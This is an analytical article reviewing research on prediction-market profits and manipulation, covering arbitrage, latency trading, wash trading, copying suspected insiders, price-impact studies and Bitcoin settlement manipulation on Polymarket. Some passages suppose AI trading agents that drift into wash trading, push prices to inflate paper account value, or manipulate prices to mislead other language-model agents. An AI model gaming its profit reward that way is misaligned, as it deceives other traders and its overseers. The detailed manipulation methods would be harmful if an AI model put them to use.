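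Traders made about $95,000 from the 13 linked pairs, or 0.2% of the total. That doesn't show how much money a better search would find. A current model should make fewer of these mistakes and could compare far more markets, including groups of three or more.

### How they counted the profit

The other 99.8% came from market rebalancing:

| Type of arbitrage | Estimated profit |
|---|---|
| Yes and No on the same question | $10.6 million |
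| Sets of outcomes of which exactly one pays | $29.0 million |
| Linked markets | $0.1 million |

Polymarket's ledger doesn't record why anyone traded, so Saguillo and colleagues had to infer which trades were arbitrage. They grouped the trades that each wallet made within 950 blocks, the batches in which the blockchain records transactions. They estimated this window at about an hour, but at roughly two seconds per block it is closer to half an hour. If a wallet bought a matching set for less than $1, they counted the difference as profit. If a trader left out unlikely outcomes, the researchers added an estimated price for the missing contracts.

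The most successful wallet made $2.0 million from 4,049 transactions. The top ten together made $8.2 million, about a fifth of the total. Saguillo and colleagues describe some of the biggest winners as bot-like because they traded so often, though two of the top ten made at most 211 transactions each.

Half an hour is too long to show that a profit was free of risk. If someone buys Yes, waits for the price to rise and then buys No within that time, the method counts the profit as arbitrage. But it is an ordinary trading profit, as in the earlier Trump example, and the trader would have lost money if the price had fallen.

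True arbitrage between Yes and No should hardly ever be possible on Polymarket, because both sides share one order book. A bid of 57 cents for Yes is also an offer to sell No at 43 cents. If the cheapest Yes costs 59 cents, buying both costs $1.02. The total can fall below $1 only if the highest bid for Yes exceeds the lowest asking price.

Saguillo and colleagues also report that when they detected a gap, the Yes and No prices typically added up to only about 60 cents. They used average prices from past trades and carried them forward for up to two and a half hours if nobody traded, so the two prices may never have been available at the same time. In one real trade, a user bought both Yes and No for less than two cents each and made $58,983. Whoever sold them either made a bad mistake or had some reason to give the money away.

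### How much survives depth, fees and timing

Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, counted only trades they could tie to a specific way of collecting the profit. They left out Yes/No pairs. In a week of order-book data from May 2026, with 308 million messages, the two sides mirrored each other exactly except for 20 isolated glitches in the data feed. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) counted a few mismatches like these as real, but it recorded competing outcomes 2 to 50 milliseconds apart, which could create a false gap while prices are moving.

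Polymarket has a converter that lets traders collect some profits on sets of outcomes before the event. Suppose No on three candidates costs 55, 68 and 74 cents, or $1.97 in total. Two of the three must lose, so the set is worth $2, and the converter pays that out immediately. Polymarket has no converter for a full set of Yes contracts, so a trader who buys such a set for 95 cents has to wait for settlement.

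Gebele and colleagues counted a conversion only if the trader had acquired the contracts in the previous ten seconds or so, and a set held for settlement only if the trader had completed it within ten minutes. For events listed up to the end of 2025, they found profits of $1.12 million, all but about $32,000 of it from conversions. The total excludes 75 conversions, apparently worth another $381,748, that three wallets made in seven minutes. These looked more like coordinated transfers than competitive trading.

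Over the same 12 months that Saguillo and colleagues studied, the stricter rules give $291,424, about 1% of the earlier $29.0 million. The stricter rules will have missed some real arbitrage, such as conversions by traders who took a minute to buy the contracts. But sets of Yes contracts completed within ten minutes earned only about $14,000 in the whole period with order books, compared with the $11.1 million that Saguillo and colleagues attribute to buying Yes in one year. Most of the $11.1 million therefore seems to depend on longer delays or missing outcomes, both of which involve risk. The stricter estimate also includes estimated values for contracts that traders had not yet sold, so not all of it is cash.

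Fees and a limited supply of contracts can remove most of the profit from what looks like a large price gap. Under Kalshi's taker fee, buying the three Yes contracts at 45, 30 and 20 cents would incur 4.3 cents in fees, leaving 0.7 cents of the five-cent profit. If only 40 contracts were on offer at 20 cents, the trader would make 28 cents in total.

Gebele and colleagues examined order books from April and May 2026. After allowing for fees and depth, they found 2,098 profitable gaps on the Yes side and only 36 on the No side, where the converter works. Of the 624 gaps in their analysis of duration, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Traders may leave these longer gaps open because closing them would tie up money until settlement. Half of the shorter gaps on the Yes side closed within about 16 seconds.

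Competition has also reduced the profit. The typical conversion's profit fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about eight cents by early 2026, and losing conversions became more common. About three-quarters of the profit went to ten wallets.

Arbitrage generally makes prices more accurate, because a set of probabilities that adds up to 95% must contain at least one error. A language model can help find links between differently worded contracts, but plain code adds up prices faster and more reliably.

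### Trading on a faster price feed

Polymarket lists contracts on whether Bitcoin will rise over the next five or 15 minutes. Suppose a seller is offering Yes at 50 cents when a jump in Bitcoin's price on Binance, a large crypto exchange, raises the value of Yes to 70 cents. A bot that detects the jump first can buy at 50 cents before the seller cancels the offer. The bot needs a formula that turns the Bitcoin price into a probability, but it doesn't need to predict where Bitcoin will go next.

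The dataset *OpenMarket* (2026) lines up Binance trades with changes in Polymarket's order book to the millisecond, so it can be used to look for such delays. According to *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Polymarket settles its shortest crypto contracts using a fast feed from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from several sources, so Binance's price only approximates the settlement price.

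There is no good estimate of how much traders make this way. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) provides the closest evidence, from 738,393 trades by 15,134 accounts over about 24 hours in the five-minute Bitcoin contract. The regular makers made $45,300 and ordinary traders lost $66,700. The makers' profit suggests that faster takers were not constantly buying from them at outdated prices. But the makers may have had fast feeds too, and a few fast takers could have made money within a group that lost overall.

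This kind of trading corrects prices slightly sooner, which matters little on a contract that settles in minutes. It can also do some harm, because market makers who fear being too slow may offer fewer contracts or charge more for them. Language models respond too slowly to compete over milliseconds, but they may have an advantage with news that arrives as text, such as a court ruling, which simple code can't interpret. The models in Prediction Arena acted only every 15 to 45 minutes, so they couldn't have competed over milliseconds or reacted quickly to news.

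### Earning the spread and exchange rewards

A market maker posts a bid to buy at 57 cents and an offer to sell at 59. If other traders accept both, it makes two cents without knowing anything about the event. Arora and Malpani put Kalshi's maker fee at a quarter of its taker fee, which would leave the maker about 1.15 cents after fees. For this reason, they advised their trading agents to use maker orders.

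The maker loses money when only one of its two orders fills, and at a bad price. If it buys a contract for 57 cents just after news cuts the contract's value to 30 cents, the 27-cent loss wipes out the profit from more than 20 successful round trips. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (2026) therefore treats the spread as payment for taking risk.

Exchanges may also pay traders to post orders. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) cites two Kalshi schemes, a liquidity incentive program and a market maker program. Polymarket pays for standing orders too. A maker that loses $40 on its trades but collects $60 in rewards makes a $20 profit despite trading badly.

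Makers may rely less on the spread than the textbook account suggests. In *Who Aggregates Information?*, 91.4% of the regular makers' profit came from contracts they held to settlement, and the rest came from buying and selling before then. They paid no fees and received no rebates on these contracts. They may have been better at estimating the chances, or ordinary traders may have overpaid while the makers took the other side. The data cover one day of one contract, so makers in election markets may earn their money differently.

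Market making usually makes prices more accurate, since a narrow spread makes it cheaper for informed traders to correct them. Rewards can weaken this benefit if they lead makers to post orders they hope nobody will accept. Simple code can update the quotes, while a language model could signal the code to withdraw them before a scheduled announcement or when a contract's wording is ambiguous.

### Selling overpriced long shots

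Bettors often pay too much for unlikely outcomes, so a bot can profit by buying No on many long shots. Suppose Yes contracts priced at 5 cents win only 4% of the time. Buying No at 95 cents then makes one cent on average, but each loss cancels the profit from 19 wins.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* examined 588 million Polymarket trades up to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3% of the money spent, while purchases at 90 cents or more gained 0.83%. These figures are consistent because a buyer who loses 19% on a 5-cent contract loses about one cent, which is a return of only about 1% for the seller who put up 95 cents.

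The size of the bias depends heavily on the averaging method. The 19.3% loss is an average weighted towards contracts that attracted more money, and its margin of error includes zero. Weighting every contract equally reduces the loss to 6.3%. Combining related contracts into events and weighting every event equally turns it into a 4.1% gain for long shots. Long shots also made money in sports. Wallets that had mostly bought favourites in the past later earned less from them than other buyers did, so following the strategy consistently did not ensure a better return.

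The rule is especially dangerous where some bettors may know the outcome. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that bets of at least $2,500 at 35 cents or less won 14% of the time across Polymarket, but 52% of the time in markets on military and defence events. Someone selling long shots in those markets would have lost heavily to these buyers.

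Selling long shots makes prices more accurate when the long shots are overpriced. The seller needs to understand bettors' habits but doesn't need to know about any particular event. A language model could improve on selling every long shot by picking out those with a real chance, but that requires forecasting.

### Buying contracts that are almost settled

Contracts that are almost certain to pay $1 often trade for less. On Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, No cost around 96 cents for months, according to *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026). The paper attributes such discounts to the delay before payment, the other uses that buyers have for their money, and the risk that something goes wrong with the platform. The price implied a 4% chance that he would return, but the discount was mostly compensation for waiting. A buyer at 96 cents earns about 4.2%,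 which is a good return over three months and an ordinary one over a year.

The profit is much smaller just before settlement. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* describes a trader who bought about $615,000 of contracts at 99.8 cents roughly ten hours before the contract settled, for a profit of around $1,230 before fees. At that price, the trade loses money on average if the chance that the contract settles against the buyer is more than 0.2%. CryptoSlate complained that big traders had pushed through a Yes on the UFO contract without evidence, so a buyer in a market like this has to predict the settlement vote as well as the facts.

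Late trading can also make an exchange look busier than it is. ReadWrite's *Polymarket Election Markets* (2026) reported in October that election markets had drawn more than $600 million, but that suspicious trades and trading in post-election contracts raised doubts about the volume. Some of the buyers may only have been waiting for payment. Buying $100 million of contracts at 99.8 cents would earn only about $200,000, so the volume greatly exaggerates the money to be made.

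Buying these contracts moves their prices closer to the truth, but by then most people already know the result. A language model could be useful here because the main risk is in the contract's wording. Saguillo and colleagues mention a market on the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, where the organisers declared two winners but Polymarket's rules allowed only one. A bot that checked the news but not the rules could have paid a high price for a contract on the wrong player.

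### Trading with oneself

In wash trading, someone trades between accounts they control, or with partners, to make a market look active. One account's gain is the other's loss, so any profit must come from elsewhere, such as exchange rewards for trading or a hoped-for giveaway to active users.

Suppose two wallets with the same owner pass 1,000 contracts back and forth 100 times at 50 cents. This creates 100,000 contracts of volume and costs nothing if there are no fees, as on Polymarket before 2026. With Kalshi's taker fee, it would cost $1,750. At 99.8 cents, the same formula gives only about $14, and the price has little room to move while the contracts change hands. False volume is therefore cheap to create in contracts on races that are already over, which is one reason to be suspicious of heavy trading in them.

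Researchers at Columbia University looked for groups of Polymarket wallets that traded mostly with one another, and flagged 14% of 1.26 million wallets (Fortune, 2025). They estimated that suspicious trading peaked at nearly 60% of volume in December 2024 and fell substantially after April 2025. These figures are uncertain because some honest market making produces similar trading patterns.

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* used a cruder test, excluding buyers who did most of their trading with very few partners. This removed 17.7% of wallets but only 3.9% of the money spent. The test also excludes anyone who has made just one trade, so many of the excluded wallets probably belonged to ordinary beginners. The two results cover different periods and don't show how much volume is fake today.

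Wash trading is harmful because it misleads people about how much money is behind a price and adds no information. A short script can do it, so a language model adds little. But an agent told to maximise profit on an exchange that rewards volume could arrive at wash trading without being told to.

### Copying suspected insiders

Anyone can watch Polymarket's ledger for a new wallet that bets a large sum on an unlikely event, and copy the bet. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective reports that some AI bots look for these patterns and alert traders.

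Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) describes 556 wallets that the Collective singled out for opening an account, winning a large long-shot bet and then often disappearing. Among them, 152 wallets that did especially well in military markets made $8 million, with a win rate of 97.2%. Anyone choosing wallets to copy before the results are known shouldn't expect to win nearly that often, because the Collective chose wallets that had already won.

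The 52% win rate for all large long-shot bets in military markets is a better guide. At that rate, speed matters a great deal, because a copier who pays 40 cents has an expected return of 30%, but one who arrives after the price has reached 60 cents has an expected loss of 13%. The 52% may be too optimistic, because many of the bets concerned the same few events and some of the winners may have been copiers. In the Collective's later study, the wallets it labelled as bots lost an average of 1%.

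Copiers may also follow a trader who has no special knowledge. After The New York Times raised questions about a trader's winning bets on Senate races, Abrams (2026), in *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting*, found that the wallet's wider trading history suggested explanations other than insider trading. A language model could check a trader's history in this way before copying a bet, but the price may move during the check.

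If the first trader has inside information, copying the trade makes the price accurate sooner. It also takes money from people who had no way of knowing that information, and in military markets it may make a secret public. If the first trader was only guessing, copying makes the price less accurate.

### Why profit is weak evidence of forecasting skill

A trader can profit without forecasting better than the market, as the earlier example of the 90% forecast showed. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* considers a case where a contract's true value, the market maker's price and the trader's estimate are three unrelated random numbers. The trader buys if their estimate is above the price and sells if it is below. They lose only when the price falls between their estimate and the true value, which happens a third of the time, so they win twice as often as they lose. Their estimates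 are as bad as the market maker's, but the market maker has to quote a price for both sides, while the trader can choose which side to take. Real prices are much more accurate than random numbers, so the advantage is smaller in practice.

A strategy that loses money on average can also look profitable by luck. A bot that pays 99.8 cents for contracts that pay out only 99.5% of the time still has about a 61% chance of winning its first 100 independent bets. An owner who ran many copies of this bot and kept only the profitable ones after 100 bets would keep about six in ten.

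An owner who picks bots by profit will therefore favour fast connections, low fees and skill at collecting rewards as well as good forecasts. Training a language model on profit has the same effect, because a dollar raises the training reward by the same amount whether it comes from a well-researched bet, wash trading, or pushing the price of a contract or its underlying asset in the right direction.

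## Moving the price: experiments in thin markets

Any order big enough to use up the best offers moves the price, whatever the trader wants. It becomes price manipulation when the trader's aim is to move the price away from what they believe the contract is worth. Suppose a Yes contract is worth 40 cents and its order book looks like this:

| Offers to sell | Contracts | Offers to buy | Contracts |
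|---|---|---|---|
| 41¢ | 1,000 | 39¢ | 1,000 |
| 42¢ | 1,000 | 38¢ | 1,000 |
| 43¢ | 1,500 | 37¢ | 1,500 |
| 44¢ | 1,500 | 36¢ | 1,500 |
| 45¢ | 2,000 | 35¢ | 2,000 |
| 46¢ | 2,000 | 34¢ | 2,000 |

A buyer who takes the five cheapest offers gets 7,000 contracts for $3,035, an average of 43.4 cents each. The cheapest remaining offer is then 46 cents, five cents higher than before. Holding the contracts to settlement loses $235 on average, because they are worth $2,800. Selling them immediately to the traders on the right of the table brings in $2,565, a loss of $470.

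### How far a dollar moves the price

Economists often summarise price impact with Kyle's lambda, the change in price per dollar of net buying (purchases minus sales). In the example, $3,035 raised the best offer by five cents, so lambda is about 1.6 cents per $1,000. To estimate it from real trades, researchers split a market's history into short intervals and fit the line

Δp = α + λq + ε,

where Δp is the change in price over an interval, q is the net buying in dollars and ε is everything else that moved the price.

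In *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) did this for Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025. The table gives their median results, with lambda converted to points (cents on a $1 contract) per $1,000.

| Category | Net buying that went with a 5-point rise | Rise per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Culture | $6,800 | 0.74 points |
| Technology | $8,144 | 0.61 points |
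| All categories | $21,773 | 0.23 points |
| Sports | $110,183 | 0.05 points |

These figures are rough. Good news about a candidate brings in buyers and raises the price at the same time, so the line partly measures the effect of the news. Ibrahim and Zaki found a clear positive effect in only 43% of the contracts they examined, and the table leaves out the rest. Qin and Yang got mostly negative values of lambda from Polymarket's ledger, which would mean buying lowers the price. Their other method gave a more sensible result, with a typical order moving the price about 0.15 points permanently and about 0.18 temporarily.

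One difficulty is knowing whether the buyer or the seller started each trade. In *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, Dubach (2026) compared trade directions inferred from Polymarket's order-book feed with the true directions recorded on the blockchain, and the sign of lambda depended on which were used in 15 of 25 markets. Ibrahim and Zaki used the blockchain. Dubach also found that the best prices held only about 14% of the contracts on offer at the ten best price levels, so a large buyer soon has to pay more, as in the example. Impact can also change a lot within one market. Dubach cites a study of the 2024 presidential contract in which lambda fell roughly tenfold as the market matured.

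### Random pushes on Manifold

To find out whether a price change caused by a trader lasts, researchers have to move randomly chosen prices and compare them with prices left alone. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, did this on Manifold, a site with thousands of markets and a play currency called mana. Users could buy mana at 100 to the dollar. They couldn't cash it out but could donate it to charity at the same rate.

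Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. In the first they bought Yes until the price rose by five percentage points, in the second they bought No until it fell by five, and in the third they did nothing. These trades created a ten-point gap between the average prices of the Yes and No groups. If other traders had fully reversed the price changes, the gap would have returned to zero.

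The effect on price was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The 60-day figure is the least certain (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 8 points) because prices drift apart for other reasons over two months.

Some markets recovered much better than others:

| Type of market | Share of the push undone in a week | Share undone in other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
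| Same question on Metaculus, a forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% | 17% |
| Total volume at or above the median | 31% | 19% |

All four differences are in the direction that Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts, but only the first is significant at the 5% level. The characteristics weren't assigned at random, so busy markets may have recovered for some reason other than being busy.

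In the model, a price might not fully recover for two reasons. First, traders have limited money and dislike risk. In a simulation with 11 traders whose beliefs ranged evenly from 0% to 100%, a price pushed from 50% to 55% had recovered only about 40% of the way by the time it settled, although nobody changed their mind. With 61 traders, it recovered about 82% of the way. Second, traders learn from the price. Someone who sees it rise may conclude that the buyer knew something, and if everyone simply adopts the market price as their own belief, the push lasts forever. A separate estimate on Metaculus gives traders something besides the price to base their beliefs on.

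### What may not carry over to real money

Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars. They pushed prices up or down by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap between the two groups fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six. It closed faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was small. Among markets with recent trading, the two currencies gave similar results, so real money by itself doesn't seem to have made much difference.

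The amount of money at stake may matter more. Manifold trades through an automated market maker. In its simplest form, the market maker holds y Yes contracts and n No contracts, quotes a Yes price of n/(n + y) and keeps y × n constant. With 1,000 of each, the price is 50%. Raising it to 55% costs about 106 mana and buys 201 contracts. A trader who was sure the true chance was still 50% could expect to make about five mana, or five cents, by pushing the price back. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market where their bet would have cost more than 200 mana, or $2, so nobody had much to gain by correcting the prices they moved.

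The median cost of pushing a Polymarket price from 50 to 55 cents is $21,773. At an average of 52.5 cents, the manipulator buys about 41,500 contracts and overpays by 2.5 cents on each. Whoever corrects the price can expect to make about $1,000, enough to justify some research.

Prices in an order book may also recover faster than on Manifold, because market makers can post new offers at the old price, while Manifold's price doesn't move until somebody trades. But Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price change of the same size to last longer in a very large market, because reversing it takes more money and an expensive bet looks better informed. They also note that a real manipulator could bet repeatedly, while they bet only once per market. Bots did much of the trading on Manifold during the experiment, so the presence of automated traders doesn't guarantee that somebody will correct a price.

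### Earlier evidence that manipulation fails

Most earlier evidence suggested that manipulators waste their money. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some participants in a laboratory market an incentive to distort the price. The other participants adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade, and the market was as accurate as it was without manipulators.

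Hanson and Oprea went further in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009). In their model, traders can pay to learn more about what a contract is worth. When a manipulator may be pushing the price, knowing the true value is more profitable, so more traders pay to find out. With the $1,000 prize from the Polymarket example, the manipulator makes research worthwhile if it costs $300, and the price may end up more accurate than if the manipulator had stayed away. If research costs $3,000, or the prize is only five cents, no one will pay for it. The argument depends on how much money is at stake and on whether informed traders are watching.

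In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006), Rhode and Strumpf studied attempts to move the odds in New York's old election betting markets and placed 15 bets of their own in two related markets on the 2000 presidential election. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their previous levels. Rasooly and Rozzi reply that the historical cases can't show what the odds would have been without the attempts, and that 15 bets in two markets are too few to detect a modest lasting effect. Both points are fair, but a presidential election attracts far more attention than the markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, which averaged 27 traders, so both studies could be right about the markets they tested.

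Laboratory results are also mixed. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that well-funded manipulators who cared only about misleading observers could make the price useless as a forecast. Porter also worked on the 2006 experiment, so the different result probably comes more from the manipulators' money and motives than from how the researchers run a laboratory.

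### How much money a manipulator needs

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, January 2026) simulated an election market with 100 well-informed bettors and one "whale", a rich bettor with a fixed and mistaken opinion. The whale needed about 40% of all the money in the market to distort the price meaningfully.

A simplified version of their model shows where the distortion comes from. Each bettor's order is proportional to their money and to the gap between their valuation and the price, m. Let the whale have a share ρ of the money and value the contract at W, while the others correctly value it at v. The price stops moving when purchases equal sales:

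(1 − ρ)(v − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0, which gives m − v = ρ(W − v).

The error in the price is the whale's share of the money times the whale's error in valuing the contract. In the simulation, the whale valued the contract about ten cents too high, so a whale with 40% of the money moved the price by about four cents. A whale who valued a 50-cent contract at 90 cents could cause the same error with 10% of the money. The 40% figure is therefore not a general safety margin, since a determined manipulator can keep buying at prices that a mistaken bettor would refuse.

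The whale's share is measured against the money in one market, so if the other bettors in a thin market have $10,000 between them, a whale needs only about $6,700 to reach 40%. But the simulation doesn't let new bettors bring in money when they notice a mispriced contract, which makes the whale look stronger than it might be on an open exchange.

Well-informed bettors made more money when the whale was present, as Hanson and Oprea would expect. The price took longer to recover when bettors were slow to change their minds or relied almost entirely on the market price. When they gave the price only small or moderate weight, the recovery was about as fast as when they ignored it.

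### Traders who may want the price itself

A campaign or its supporters might accept a trading loss in return for better-looking odds. In the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential race, one trader on Intrade, an exchange that has since closed, lost almost $4 million betting on Mitt Romney. Rothschild and Sethi found in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (2016) that this trader had supplied about a third of the money bet on Romney in that period. The trader may have wanted to make Romney look competitive, been hedging another investment, or believed Romney would win.

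A trader who places a large bet may sincerely expect to win it. Smart and colleagues cite a French trader's $45 million bet on Donald Trump in 2024, which temporarily raised Trump's price on Polymarket. The bet paid off when Trump won.

The most recent case remains an allegation. In August 2026, Inkl described a Haaretz investigation into a Polymarket account called 25xp, which had bet about $40,000 that Benjamin Netanyahu would remain prime minister of Israel after the October election. The investigation suggested that the aim might have been to influence the odds as well as to profit. The account held about a quarter of the bets on Netanyahu, according to IsraelInfo's *«Гаарец»: кто накачивает ставки на победу Нетаньяху на Polymarket*. In the most prominent fifth of Polymarket's markets, a five-point move typically came with about $57,000 of net buying, so $40,000 might have moved the price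 three or four points, or more if the contract was still thinly traded.

IsraelInfo's *Миллионы долларов за ночь* reports that just before voting began, Polymarket gave Netanyahu a 27.5% chance and his rival Gadi Eizenkot 56%. The first exit polls put Netanyahu ahead, and the odds reversed overnight. If somebody had been pushing his price up, the market still underrated him. The Jerusalem Post's *Polymarket probes suspicious bets on Netanyahu's Likud victory* describes a separate inquiry into bets by hundreds of new accounts, some of which reportedly cashed out more than $100,000. Such profits could also point to inside information.

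Odds matter more to a campaign if the press repeats them. Ibrahim and Zaki found that news articles quoted a market's odds about a third more often after a sharp move backed by one-sided trading, though news could have caused both the trading and the quotation. Only about 1.4% of such moves were followed by a quotation within a week. Obscure markets are cheap to move, but the press rarely quotes them. Dividing the typical cost of a five-point move by the chance of a quotation gives a cost per quotation of $0.7 million to $1 million for both obscure and prominent markets. This is an overestimate, because the buyer gets contracts for the money and can sell them later.

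### When moving a price pays

A bot trading only for profit gains nothing just by making an outcome look more likely, and buying a contract to push up its price and then selling it usually loses money. If a sale lowers the price as much as a purchase of the same size raises it, a bot whose buying pushes the price from 50 to 55 cents pays an average of 52.5 cents per contract. Selling the contracts immediately pushes the price back to 50 and brings in the same average, so the bot breaks even before fees and the bid-ask spread, and loses money after them.

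Waiting makes things worse if other traders correct the price. On Manifold, about three-quarters of the price change remained after a week, so a price pushed from 50 to 55 would be around 53.75. Selling would then lower it to about 48.75, at an average of 51.25, and the bot would lose more than a cent per contract. The bot profits only if the price is above 55 when it starts selling, so somebody else has to push it higher.

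Some traders might do that. In the order book at the start of this section, the bot paid an average of 43.4 cents. If other traders see the jump and bid 45 cents for all 7,000 contracts, the bot can sell to them for a $115 profit. The bots that copy suspected insiders are obvious targets, since anyone can open a new wallet and bet heavily on an unlikely event. Rasooly and Rozzi also suggest that a manipulator could move prices by posting comments, which a language model is much better suited to do than a simple script. A trader can also attract followers by placing false orders that it means to cancel.

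A bot can also gain on paper by moving the price. Suppose it holds 10,000 Yes contracts, which its owner values at the last traded price of 40 cents. If it buys the 7,000 contracts, the last price becomes 45 cents. The old contracts appear to have gained $500 and the new ones $115, although nobody has offered to buy any of them at that price. In a nearly empty order book where the cheapest offer is 60 cents, buying a single contract would add $2,000 to the apparent value of the original 10,000. An agent trained to increase this account value could learn to push prices without ever finding anyone to sell to. Valuing positions at what existing bidders would pay, or only after the contracts settle, removes most of this reward.

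Other bots may treat the price as evidence about the event, as the models that Afifi and colleagues tested did. If a bot raises the price in a thin market on one exchange, forecasting agents that read that price may pay more for the same contract on a deeper exchange, where the manipulator can sell to them. This works only if the agents give the thin market too much weight and the profit on the second exchange exceeds the loss on the first. No trading bot has been documented doing this to language-model agents, but it would be possible because the agents tend to follow prices.

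The last possibility is that the trader has a stake elsewhere that depends on the price. Naked Capitalism's *a failed attempt at market manipulation* (2024) describes traders who used about $2.5 million to push prices in Polymarket's main presidential markets. They hoped to win about $130,000 on a side bet about which candidate those markets would favour. The attempt failed, but they limited their loss to a few thousand dollars by selling their contracts. A trader can also push the price of an asset such as Bitcoin just before a prediction-market contract settles on it.

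## Moving the asset behind the contract: Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin market

In 2026, a small group of traders appear to have made millions of dollars by betting on Bitcoin's price on Polymarket and then moving that price on Binance seconds before the bets settled. The evidence comes from *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by David Dai and Ruizhe Jia of Stanford University and Shihao Yu of Singapore Management University. If the paper is right, this was outcome manipulation, because the traders changed Bitcoin's actual price and Polymarket settled the bets correctly under its rules.

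### The contract and its price feed

Polymarket starts a new round of this contract every five minutes, day and night. An Up contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of the round is at or above its price at the start, which traders call the strike. Otherwise, a Down contract pays $1. Trading began on February 12, 2026. In a typical round, about 105,000 contracts change hands on Polymarket, while Binance customers trade $3.15 million of Bitcoin.

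Moving a large market to win a bet in a small one may be profitable because the manipulator only has to move the price slightly, at one moment. Bitcoin typically moves 6.6 basis points (hundredths of a percent) in five minutes, or $66 if one bitcoin costs $100,000. In a close round, the price may be only a few dollars from the strike.

The market resolved using a price feed from Chainlink. Several data providers each average prices across many exchanges, and the network then takes middle values to remove outliers. A trader can still change the prices that go into the feed, although the feed itself may well be "tamper-resistant", as Bankless' *Polymarket Integrates Chainlink to Automate Resolutions* called it. Arbitrage keeps prices on different exchanges close together, so moving the price on Binance soon moves it on the others. In a sample from March and April, Binance's price finished on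 the same side of the strike as the official result about 85% of the time, and always did when Bitcoin had moved more than about 13 basis points.

### Why a manipulator holds back, and why others pay

Dai and colleagues model the scheme as a game. In their numerical example, Bitcoin's true value is either $1 above or $1 below the strike, with equal odds. On the spot market, where people trade Bitcoin itself, 30% of ordinary orders come from someone who knows which, and the rest are random. A manipulator who doesn't know the true value buys an Up contract for 50 cents. One ordinary spot order then arrives, and the manipulator can place the last spot order before settlement.

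If the ordinary order is a purchase, the price rises to 30 cents above the strike. Up is then certain to pay, so the manipulator does nothing. If the order is a sale, the price falls to 30 cents below the strike, and Up will lose unless the manipulator steps in. The manipulator makes a late purchase that brings the price back to the strike, which gives Up an even chance. The manipulator overpays by 30 cents for the Bitcoin but gains an average of 50 cents from the contract, for an average profit of 20 cents.

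This works because the spot market maker raises its price after a purchase, in case the buyer knows something. The more often manipulators buy late, the less the market maker raises its price in response. In the example, a manipulator makes about 10 cents per contract by taking part very rarely, 5 cents by taking part in 4% of rounds, and almost nothing by taking part in 8%. Total profit is highest at about 4%.

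Ordinary buyers lose even if they never trade with the manipulator. Suppose one of them holds Up, Bitcoin's price falls below the strike, and someone other than the manipulator buys Bitcoin at the end. The market maker suspects manipulation, so the price recovers less than it otherwise would, and Up's chance of paying is 37% instead of 50%. Across all cases, the contract pays an ordinary buyer 47 cents on average. It still costs 50 cents because Up and Down are symmetric and so have the same price, and if both cost less, anyone could buy the pair for less than the dollar it pays.

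### The last ten seconds on Binance

The five-minute contract's launch on February 12 created a natural experiment. Dai and colleagues compared Binance trading over the next eight weeks with trading from July to early October 2025, before Polymarket launched this family of contracts. They measured net order flow, which is takers' purchases minus their sales, in each ten-second slice of a round. Relative to the rest of the round, flow in the last ten seconds was 50% higher than in the earlier period, and the price moved 15% more.

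Bitcoin trading could have changed for other reasons between those periods, so comparing rounds within the same eight weeks is more convincing. In about 6% of rounds, Up cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the close, and a small push to Bitcoin's price could decide the result. The late jump in order flow was 3.9 times as large in these near-even rounds as in the others.

Within ten seconds of settlement, Bitcoin's price also reversed about a quarter of its final move in near-even rounds and a tenth in the others. There was no such reversal before the launch. A price change caused by real news should last. Most of the movement did last, however, so much of the late trading may have been ordinary.

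Market makers acted as the model predicts. In near-even rounds, those on Polymarket cut their standing offers near the going price by about 64%, since they might be trading against a manipulator. Market makers on Binance had less to fear from buyers with no inside knowledge, and offers there rose by about 19%.

### Favourites that lost

To find likely pushes, Dai and colleagues divided the size of the flow in each round's final ten seconds by the typical flow earlier in that round. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 of 16,073 rounds, as manipulated. The final flow in these rounds averaged $1.7 million, compared with about $18,000 in a typical earlier slice. These rounds were unusually common overnight and at weekends, when the same amount of money moves Bitcoin further.

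"Suspect" is a better word than "manipulated" because a top-tenth cut-off always labels a tenth of the rounds, even if nobody is cheating. The table shows how often the underdog won when a suspect push favoured it. The last two columns cover the period after August 14, when Polymarket settled rounds using a 60-second average price.

| Favourite's price | Underdog's wins with a push, Feb–Apr | Normal rounds, Feb–Apr | Underdog's wins with a push, Aug–Oct | Normal rounds, Aug–Oct |
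|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60¢ | 65.4% | 41.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70¢ | 68.3% | 29.1% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80¢ | 54.3% | 17.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90¢ | 54.4% | 8.7% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90–100¢ | 34.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

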